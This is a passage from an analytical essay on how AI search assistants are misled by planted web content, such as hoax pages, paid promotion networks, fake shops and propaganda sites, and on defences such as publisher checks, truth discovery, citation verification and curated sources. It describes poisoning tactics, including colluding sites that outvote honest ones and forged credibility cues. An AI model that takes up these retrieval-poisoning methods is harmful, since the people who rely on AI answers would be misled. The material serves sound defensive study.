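Topical match failed as a cue here, as it did with the Cactus Gravity Protocol. The questions also contained terms the attacker had chosen, as if someone had already told the user to look them up. The 31% figure therefore applies to people the attacker has already reached, not to someone who asks a general question, such as one about food supplements.

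In early 2026 a BBC reporter invented a title for himself as a hot-dog-eating champion. According to his own account, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools then gave users answers describing how good he was at it. Presumably no other page covered the subject, so his was the best match.

Lily Ray, a search marketing specialist, invented an update to Google's ranking system and described it in a handful of AI-generated posts. Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity repeated it as fact, according to *I watched an SEO fake a Google update* (Bernstein, 2026). Recency failed as a signal of reliability here. Recent pages are usually the best sources on a recent event, but if the event is made up, nobody has had time to deny it.

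In June 2026 Reddit users spread a story that Vice President Vance had bitten President Trump and given him rabies. Antipov (2026), in *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством*, reports that fake posts, screenshots and a mock website helped the story get past AI search tools. DuckDuckGo's AI produced the false claim that Trump had died of the disease (Tom's Guide, *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*). Agreement between sources failed as a signal of reliability because several versions of one joke looked like separate reports. Before the hoax, few of the many honest web pages about Trump would have had any reason to mention that he didn't have rabies.

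We can't estimate a failure rate from stunts like these, because the reporter probably wouldn't have written about a false title that every chatbot ignored.

### A paperweight company and its critic

Ahrefs, which sells search marketing software, invented a luxury paperweight company called Xarumei in late 2025 and asked eight AI tools 56 questions about it. Ahrefs gave the company an official website with an FAQ page that denied rumours about it. It also published three false stories about the company elsewhere, in a blog post, a Reddit thread and a Medium article that posed as an investigation.

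The Medium article first debunked claims from the other two, then made up its own. Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode all relied on it over the FAQ, according to Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*. The two ChatGPT models did much better, citing the FAQ in 84% of their answers. Claude's answers consistently stated that the company didn't exist, without Claude ever reading the company's website.

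Ahrefs concluded that the most detailed story wins, even if it is false. Roger Montti of Search Engine Journal disagreed, according to PPC Land's summary of his objections. He said that 49 of the 56 questions were leading. One asked about the defect rate of Xarumei's glass paperweights, which assumes that the company exists and makes defective ones. In its FAQ, the company also declined to disclose facts such as its location and staff numbers, so only the false pages contained an answer. Montti also argued that an invented company has no track record, so its website had no more authority than the Medium article.

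His first two objections are strong. The test suggests that many tools prefer a page that answers the question to one that declines to, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would choose between two pages that both answer it. The third is less convincing, because even a new company should be a more reliable source for its own address than a stranger on Medium. The tools could at least have pointed out that the sources disagreed.

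Topical match and style misled the five tools, since the Medium article had the right details and the tone of a fact-check. Ahrefs advises companies to publish more specific information about themselves, but it sells search marketing software and so has a commercial interest in that advice.

A similar test by Fractl, a marketing agency, found that AI models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of runs (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). The 100% figure is the worst case. About half of the recommended brands changed when the researchers repeated a question, so a single run is weak evidence.

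### Paid recommendations

Some companies already pay for this kind of exposure. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers advertising GEO or closely related services. Among those that listed prices, entry prices ranged from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. The researchers paid one vendor $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. The vendor promoted it in 13 public posts within half an hour, and the Chinese assistant Doubao cited one of them within the next hour. This was the researchers' only purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services work.

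*GEOHunter* measured a much larger operation in China. The researchers bought two articles about a fictitious company, then searched for other accounts that promoted the same clients as the accounts that published those articles. They traced 1,985 accounts on three platforms, with 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid promotions. The accounts posed as news outlets or experts, but on the video platform Bilibili their median follower count was nine.

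In October 2026, the researchers asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, to recommend products in categories where the network had clients. Of the cited pages they could retrieve, between 4.5% and 20% came from the network. The lower figure counts only articles by accounts the researchers had identified. The higher figure also counts copies on other sites and every page that names the client, including genuine coverage.

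In a second set of 334 answers, the assistants named the network's clients 52% of the time, a high rate for lesser-known brands, compared with 68% for a leading brand in the same category. The paid articles may not fully explain the clients' rate, because a company that pays for articles may also advertise elsewhere or make a good product.

When the researchers asked Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, to rank road bike makers, two of its three answers described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". The "king" was a client that the network had promoted in 1,185 articles. The brand or the hierarchy appeared in the titles of 51 of the 98 pages Wenxin cited. Wenxin appears to have treated one campaign as agreement among many writers.

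Questions about which bicycle to buy are ordinary, unlike those about an imaginary protocol. But the researchers chose these categories because the network targeted them, so the 4.5% to 20% range doesn't apply to shopping questions in general. They also counted a citation as exposure whether or not the article was false, and a paid recommendation can still be for a decent bicycle.

### Fake shops

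Shoppers can lose money if an assistant trusts the wrong site. Podqi, a brand-protection company, published a test in November 2026 that covered 6,795 answers, according to Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*. The questions concerned about 151 brands and asked, for example, where to buy the brand or what its regional websites were. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports how often each chatbot showed a site that impersonated a retailer, posed as a defunct one or sold counterfeits:

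| Chatbot | Answers showing a risky site |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 8% |
| Gemini | 4% |

Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it. If Podqi asked each chatbot the same number of questions, about one answer in 20 recommended a risky shop. That rate is high enough to matter, but much lower than the success rates for invented topics.

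The site name was probably the cue that failed, since a fake shop usually has the brand's name in its address. Topical match may also have contributed. Questions about regional websites were among those most likely to bring up risky sites, and if a brand has no website for a particular country, any page presented as one is fake. Smaller brands fared worse than large ones. Podqi has a commercial interest in finding fake shops, but its figures are specific enough for someone else to check.

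Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found cases in which ChatGPT recommended fake versions of British shops' websites, but did not report how often this happened. One site copied Russell & Bromley, a shoe retailer that went into administration in January 2026. Android Authority explains that scammers put up lookalike pages because shoppers were still searching for the old site. The retailer's name kept its reputation after the business had gone, much as an expired domain keeps its inbound links.

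In 2025, Netcraft, which sells protection against phishing, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to the sites of 50 brands. The models gave 131 addresses, and the brands didn't control 34% of them. Most of those domains were unregistered or inactive, so a criminal could claim one later. Those answers didn't depend on a bad page, but Netcraft also found that Perplexity had recommended a fake login page for the bank Wells Fargo. The page was on Google Sites, a free hosting service, so the reputable name in its address was Google's, not the bank's.

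### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin news in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. It concluded that the network was influencing chatbots by flooding the web with articles. If so, agreement between sources failed as a signal of reliability, because the network's sites repeat one another.

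Alyukov and colleagues replied later that year with a test of four chatbots. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% cited websites linked to the Kremlin, often with a warning. According to Guerra and colleagues, Alyukov's team traced these citations to data voids rather than to flooding. On this view, topical match was the weak cue, because a chatbot cited a Pravda site when it found little else on the question.

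Much of the gap between 33% and 5% probably comes from differences in the questions. NewsGuard built its test around 15 false claims that the network had spread, and some of its prompts were leading or asked for help in spreading the claim. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it gives a poor estimate of how often they affect users. NewsGuard also sells AI companies data about false claims, so it benefits if they see the problem as serious.

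The two explanations overlap, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids even if none were written to fill them. But the data void explanation has better evidence. It explains why chatbots cite these sites on obscure questions and rarely on familiar ones, while volume alone should affect both.

Chatbots may also have improved. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard researchers helped write 30 questions about false claims from China, Iran and Russia that had first appeared since December 2025. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", though some of the AI summaries above search results did worse. The questions differed from those used in 2025, so the comparison is only suggestive.

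Governments evidently still think it is worth trying to get chatbots to trust planted sources. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a website for a supposed American think tank that published a hundred unsigned reports in nine days. An advertising firm created the site with Israeli government money, according to a researcher at the Quincy Institute, which studies US foreign policy. The name "think tank" is meant to signal expertise, but the column gives no figures on whether any chatbot accepted it.

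### What to expect from an ordinary question

Most of the high failure rates come from questions about things that don't exist. The programming debate in the Fudan test is a better guide to how these products handle familiar subjects. About 5% of answers in that part cited a planted article, and only about 1% repeated its false details. The nine planted articles were a tiny share of what the products could find on the web. A campaign with hundreds of thousands of articles could have more effect, as the Chinese network apparently did.

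For everyday questions, misused sources may be more common than planted ones. Petrova (2026) reports in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* that one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited source. An unsupported claim can still be true. Bernstein relays a New York Times analysis in which 91% of AI Overviews were accurate, but 56% of the accurate ones cited sources that were bad, irrelevant or didn't support them. On those figures, about half of all the answers were right but cited poor evidence. The 9% that were wrong include mistakes unrelated to the source.

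Users can't tell in advance which of their questions are risky. Someone who asks for a small brand's German website has no reason to suspect that the only matching page might be fake. Estimating how often people ask such questions would require a random sample of real queries, and Liu and colleagues note that AI companies don't make their users' queries public.

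## What works better than trusting a proxy signal?

In most of those failures, a page matched the question well and nothing in the search results showed that it was wrong. An agent can do some of the checking itself by looking up the publisher, comparing what several sources claim, or tracing a claim to its origin. An operator can also have people approve sites in advance. All of these methods still depend on trusting something, and they take more work than reading a domain name.

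### Looking up the publisher

Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, automated a version of the lateral reading that professional fact-checkers do. A media background check is a short text about an outlet's owners, funding, political leanings and record with fact-checkers. Software produces one in four steps:

1. A language model drafts the check from memory, given only the outlet's name.
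2. The software runs seven fixed Google searches about the outlet and keeps the top 30 results of each.
3. A smaller model looks in those results for the answer to a set question.
4. The first model adds each answer to the draft.

Schlichtkrull tested the checks by having GPT-4 answer contested questions from one web page at a time, with and without a check on the page's publisher. Eleven researchers compared the answers and preferred the one written with the check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the one without it in 26. They also rated the answers with checks as less misleading (1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.6). These opinions don't measure accuracy, and an answer that warns about its source may seem less misleading even if its claims are false.

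The checks were also very incomplete. With search, GPT-3.5 recovered 26.1% of the facts in the human-written checks from the rating organisation MBFC and contradicted 6.3%. The scoring was somewhat harsh, since the human-written checks scored only 84.1% when the software compared them with themselves. Many of the missing facts were names, which hardly matter, but in a sample of ten checks Schlichtkrull also found three missing reports of failed fact-checks.

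*MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) repeated the test with eight models and 200 outlets. The models recovered only 25% to 30% of the facts, even though they were given a stored collection of 21,921 documents that included pages MBFC's own writers had cited. None of the eight is a current leading model, and an agent that chose its own searches might do much better.

It also matters where the agent uses the information. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, collected 611 claims for which Google returned both supporting and opposing pages. They then supplied MBFC's assessments of the publishers to three small models at different stages:

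| Use of the assessments | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Remove pages from low-rated publishers | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Rank text by relevance plus credibility | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Show the assessment beside the text | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |

Ranking by credibility made every model less accurate, probably because the most credible publisher often didn't have the most relevant evidence. Giving the models the credibility assessments helped a little. But the correct answer was "no" for 486 of the 611 claims, so always answering "no" would have scored 79.5%, about the same as the best result in the table. When true and false claims were weighted equally, the assessments still improved the scores of Llama and Mistral by about two points each, so the gain is probably real but small.

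MBFC has no entry for many sites and, according to *WildSEEK* (2026), covers only Western sources. When Ge and colleagues filled the gaps with checks written by a model, removing low-rated publishers lowered accuracy for all three models by 0.3 to 4.3 points.

A background check on a source relies on other web pages, which must be trusted too. Schlichtkrull calls this "turtles all the way down". For an obscure publisher, the search may find nothing, or only pages the publisher wrote. *Attacks by Content* (2025) argues that agents need a defined behaviour for such cases. Without one, a model may treat missing information as a bad sign. In an example from Eldifrawi and colleagues, Llama 3.3 gave one site a low rating because it couldn't find anything about it, and gave another a medium rating because it wrongly guessed from the name that it was a local newspaper. It is more sensible to rate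 an unknown publisher as "unknown" and leave the starting odds unchanged.

### Judging sources by their claims

Truth discovery works without reputations. Like Knowledge-Based Trust, it alternates between weighting claims by their sources and scoring sources by their claims. Suppose four websites describe a small museum that really opened in 1912, has 40 rooms and was the work of an architect called Lind:

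| Question | Site A | Site B | Site C | Site D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening year | 1912 | 1912 | 1912 | 1921 |
| Architect | Lind | Lind | Berg | Lind |
| Number of rooms | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

1. Every site starts with one vote. The years split three to one for 1912 and the architects three to one for Lind, but the number of rooms is a tie.
2. Each site's score is the share of its answers that won, with half a point for a tie. A and B get 2.5 out of 3, or 0.83. C and D get 1.5 out of 3, or 0.50.
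3. The sites vote again, with their scores as weights. Forty rooms now gets 1.67 votes and 60 rooms gets 1.00, so 40 wins.
4. The new scores are 1.00 for A and B and 0.33 for C and D. Another vote gives the same answers, so the process stops.

The method broke the tie correctly because A and B had better records on the other questions. Suppose one person sets up two more sites, E and F. Both give the correct year and architect and claim that the museum has 60 rooms.

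| Final result | Four sites | With E and F |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for 40 rooms | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Votes for 60 rooms | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| Score of A and B | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Score of C and D | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Score of E and F | – | 1.00 |

The false answer wins easily. The two colluding sites finish with perfect scores, while the two honest and accurate sites are marked down. More rounds don't help, because each one starts from the wrong answer.

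Counting E and F as one site isn't enough either, because 60 rooms still wins the first vote by three to two. To get the correct answer, the software must also keep the scores from before E and F appeared. The pair would then enter with a single vote, and 40 rooms would win by 2.00 to 1.67. Truth discovery therefore needs outside information about which sources copy which, and it works better when sources have a track record that newcomers can't quickly acquire.

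### Reliability scores inside the search system

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, built truth discovery into a search system. Before anyone uses it, the system puts a set of test questions to each source separately, and a language model answers using only that source's documents. Software changes any answer the documents don't support to "I don't know" and groups answers that mean the same thing. The system then runs the loop from the museum example, with two refinements. A source loses nothing for questions it doesn't cover, and its vote depends on how much better it does than chance:

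weight = *N* × (share of its answers that won) − 1

*N* is the number of sources, which is also the largest number of different answers they could give. With four sources, one whose answers win 25% of the time has a weight of zero.

When a user asks a question, the system works down the list from the most reliable source and stops once it has found four with relevant material. With 1,000 simulated sources, consulting all of them used about 627,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and cost 9.6 cents per question. Consulting four used about 5,400 tokens and cost less than a tenth of a cent, while accuracy fell from 78.0% to 76.8%.

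Hwang and colleagues also simulated nine sources, some of which gave false information 90% of the time. Simple majority voting failed once more than four of the nine were bad, while their system performed much better. But each simulated source had its own chance of being wrong, and they didn't model sources that coordinate as E and F did. Jiao and colleagues likewise criticize this kind of agreement because it can overcount copies.

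The system also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news, using Google News to check their claims. Its estimates were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, compared with 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74 from fact-checkers' verdicts and manual checks. News claims suit the method because many outlets cover them. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialised topics offer fewer sources to compare, and that a reliable source could suddenly start publishing falsehoods, for example after someone hacks its account. The scores would not reflect the change until the next update, as would have happened with the CDC's vaccine page.

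A score is useful only if the model writing the answer uses it. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) found that ChatGPT made little use of credibility labels in its prompt, so the researchers trained models on about 15,000 examples with labelled documents. This approach, called credibility-aware generation, teaches a model to use the labels but not to assign them. Software set some of the training labels to high, medium or low according to how well the text matched the query, which measures relevance.

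Later systems try to supply the missing score, and they differ mainly in where it comes from. *CrEst* (2025) estimates it from how far the retrieved documents are from one another, which sounds vulnerable to collusion if closeness counts in a document's favour. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) passes trust between related documents, then ranks them with this formula:

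ranking score = α × trust + (1 − α) × relevance

With α at 0.5, a document with trust of 0.9 and relevance of 0.5 scores 0.70. A document with trust of 0.4 and relevance of 0.95 scores 0.675, so it ranks just below the first even though it is much closer to the question. Ge and colleagues found that a similar combination lowered accuracy. The newer system also shows the trust scores to the model, which worked better in Ge and colleagues' tests.

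*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives each source a starting weight based on its type, with 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.50 for blogs and 0.35 for unknown sources, then adjusts the weights using feedback on the results. After ten simulated queries, the government weight had risen to 0.995, while the blog weight stayed at 0.50 because no blog had reached the top five. A low starting weight can therefore keep a good blog from ever getting the feedback that would raise its weight.

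*ReliableRAG* (2026) has a model score credibility from 0 to 10. The model scores a credible document above one that isn't credible about 86% of the time, but it does so for individual facts only 67% of the time. Judging whether a document looks sound is evidently easier than judging whether a sentence in it is true. *ArbGraph* (2026) works on claims instead of documents, settling the most important contradictions first and revising its decisions as it goes. Claims are a better unit because good publishers make mistakes, but the method still has to decide which of two conflicting claims has stronger support.

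### Following a claim to its source

Tracing a claim to its origin avoids counting copies as separate evidence, because ten articles about one study all lead back to that study. The first difficulty is finding the study. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which describes an annual competition for fact-checking software, gives the example of a post that says a "Stanford study shows that vaccines don't work" without linking to it. The software has to search a collection of papers for the one the post mentions.

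*DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (Schofield, Tian and colleagues, 2025) scored 0.58 on this task, compared with 0.43 for plain word matching, and came 16th of 30 teams. A system gets 1 point if the right paper is first in its list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third and so on, with no points after fifth place. A score of 0.58 could mean that the right paper came first 58% of the time and was missing from the top five the rest of the time. The task is easier than tracing real claims because the right paper is always in the collection, whereas a claim on the web may have no study behind it.

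*Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) has a model read the candidate papers and judge whether each one supports the claim. It also instructs the model to be more confident if the post making the claim mentions one of the paper's authors or its journal. This helps identify which paper the post means, though anyone can mention an author or journal in a post.

An agent can also trace a claim correctly but fail to pass on the result. Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o about 100 claims that rested on a single weak origin, and it classified 97 correctly. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers still presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own verdict as a label reduced that number to three. When the researchers supplied correct verdicts to four OpenAI models, the models presented none of 400 weak claims as fact and accepted all 384 well-supported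 ones. An operator who splits research between several agents should therefore pass on the verdict explicitly, although later agents would presumably accept a wrong verdict just as readily.

### Checking that the source supports the claim

Once an agent has a source, it can check whether the source supports what the answer says. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, did this for reports by 14 models on 130 research questions. Software extracted each sentence with its citation and fetched the page, and another model compared the two. These are six of the models:

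| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

So a working link to a relevant page is a poor sign that the page supports the sentence. The last column is probably too pessimistic, because the judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page and would have missed support further down. The software also applied each citation to any uncited sentences before it in the same passage, even though the citation may have belonged only to its own sentence.

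More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. They blame information overload. If deeper searches turn up longer documents, the judge's 5,000-character limit may account for part of the fall.

Seo and colleagues found a different pattern in ordinary search answers. As the number of citations per answer rose, the share of citations that misrepresented their source fell from 35% to 28%, but the share from unsuitable sources rose from 22% to 31%. So neither a high nor a low number of citations reliably indicates quality, and an operator has to check the actual citations.

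Software can do most of this checking, but it has to fetch every cited page and run a second model over it. Many pages can't be fetched, which is a harder limit. Seo and colleagues could retrieve only 58.3% of the 396,670 addresses their models cited, partly because many forums block automated visitors. Checking whether a claim is true takes much longer than checking its citation. According to research cited by Nichols and colleagues, verifying one claim can take a journalist a full day.

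A citation check can't catch a false claim that the answer quotes correctly from a page. *WildSEEK* uses fact-checking software that searches again for evidence on each claim, so it can catch the error if Google finds better pages. DREAM's factuality score also searches again for evidence on each claim.

### Restricting an agent to approved sources

With a list of approved sources, people check the sources once so that the agent doesn't have to. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of this approach. They tested a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, ahead of Iceland's August 2026 referendum on reopening membership talks. A Gemini model answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles the service had already vetted and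 once from the open web. Five students with a background in European affairs reviewed most of the answers.

| | Vetted articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Factually accurate, among those that answered | 89% | 85% |
| At least one source criticised by a reviewer | 6% | 35% |

The last row isn't a fair comparison, because reviewers could mark vetted articles only as outdated, but they could mark web pages as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The difference in accuracy is small enough that it could be due to chance.

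Taken at face value, the percentages mean that for every 100 questions, the model would give about 43 accurate and 5 inaccurate answers using the vetted articles, and about 78 accurate and 14 inaccurate answers using the web. Restricting it to the vetted articles prevents roughly 8 wrong answers but loses 35 right ones. The restriction is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least four times as much harm as a right answer does good, which could easily be true for drug doses but probably isn't for travel tips. The vetted articles dated from 2011 to 2013, so a well-maintained collection should lose fewer right answers. When the articles didn't cover a question, the model's response usually stated this, which is the right behaviour for a public service.

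Putting a list of trusted domains in the prompt is much weaker than enforcing it. Einarsson and colleagues added such a list to the instructions for web search and asked the model to prefer those domains. In a controlled comparison, this raised the share of citations to listed domains from 12% to 21%. The researchers counted only whether a site was on the list, so some of the other 79% of citations may have been to good sources.

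Filtering by whole domain is also crude. Reviewers criticised several citations to Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news site, but every complaint about trustworthiness concerned opinion pieces by members of the public, not the site's reporting. A filter that works on URL paths could separate reporting from opinion pieces if the publisher keeps them in different sections.

Lists of approved sites disadvantage small sites most, because nobody is likely to add a specialist's blog to a general list. Yao and colleagues note that a respected academic blog may offer more expertise on its subject than a better-linked news site. Einarsson and colleagues worry about the editorial power of whoever keeps the list, especially when a public body does. A reasonable compromise is to search the approved sites first, go to the open web only when they have no answer, and tell the user which happened. This keeps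 most of the coverage, but the questions that reach the open web will tend to be the obscure ones, on which it is least reliable.

### Testing a cue before relying on it

Operators will keep using cues because nobody can trace every claim, but they can at least test first how well a cue predicts reliability on the questions their agent actually gets. For example, the operator of a health agent could check whether pages that name a medical reviewer are more reliable before favouring them.

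The operator samples 200 pages from the agent's own search results, because those are the pages the cue will be used to sort. The pages should come from many different sites. Pages from one publisher tend to share habits and errors, so twenty of them provide much less information than twenty pages from separate sites.

Two people label each page for accuracy by checking it against medical guidelines, with the reviewer's name and the site's branding hidden so that neither can influence the label. In the Icelandic study, two or more people scored only 18% of the reviewed answers, and the researchers couldn't estimate how reliable the complaints about sources were. They paid about €10 per review. At that price, two labels for each of 200 pages would cost about €4,000, though checking a medical page may well take longer.

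**Count the cue in each group.** Say that 140 pages turn out to be accurate and 60 inaccurate:

| | Accurate pages | Inaccurate pages |
|---|---|---|
| Names a medical reviewer | 84 | 18 |
| Doesn't | 56 | 42 |
| Share with the cue | 60% | 30% |

**Compute the likelihood ratio and its uncertainty.** The ratio is 60% ÷ 30% = 2.0. The usual 95% interval comes from the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is:

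√(1/84 − 1/140 + 1/18 − 1/60) = 0.21

Multiplying 0.21 by 1.96 gives 0.41, and *e* to the power 0.41 is about 1.5. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by 1.5 gives an interval from 1.3 to 3.0. A page with a named reviewer is therefore accurate about 82% of the time, compared with 70% for all pages, but the true figure could plausibly be from 76% to 88%. With 800 pages, the interval for the ratio would narrow to 1.6–2.5.

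Labelling mistakes make a useful cue look weaker than it is. If the labellers got a random 10% of each group wrong, a true ratio of 2.0 would appear as about 1.6.

**The operator repeats the test with forged examples.** They make private copies of the 42 inaccurate pages that lack the cue and give someone a small budget to add it convincingly. If the agent only looks for a name, nearly every attempt will work. Suppose 36 do. The cue would then appear on 54 of the 60 inaccurate pages and the ratio would drop to 0.67, so a named reviewer would count against a page. Half as much forgery would be enough to make the cue uninformative. If the publishers of 21 of the 42 pages tried, with the same success rate, 18 more pages would have the cue and the ratio would be exactly 1.

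If the agent also looks for the reviewer on a hospital's staff page, and only 3 of the 42 forgeries pass, the ratio falls only to 1.7, assuming the other counts stay the same. This second version requires an extra lookup per page, but it is the only one worth using for topics where people make money from bad advice.

Comparing the agent's answers with and without the cue tests whether the cue improves them, which a ratio above 1 doesn't guarantee. MBFC's ratings probably carry information about publishers, but Ge and colleagues got worse answers when they added the ratings to the ranking.

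**The operator should repeat the test later.** In a hypothetical new sample six months later, with the same numbers of accurate and inaccurate pages as the first, the cue appears on 84 of the accurate pages and 27 of the inaccurate ones. The ratio is now 1.3, with an interval from 1.0 to 1.8. A drop this large would happen by chance about one time in eight, so it doesn't prove that publishers have started faking the cue. But the operator shouldn't wait for proof before giving the cue less weight and labelling more pages.

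The operator should also repeat the test after changing the model, the search tool or even the output format. Einarsson and colleagues ran the same model on the same questions in two slightly different setups, a few days apart. The model never cited Iceland's public broadcaster in the first setup but cited it 50 times in the second.
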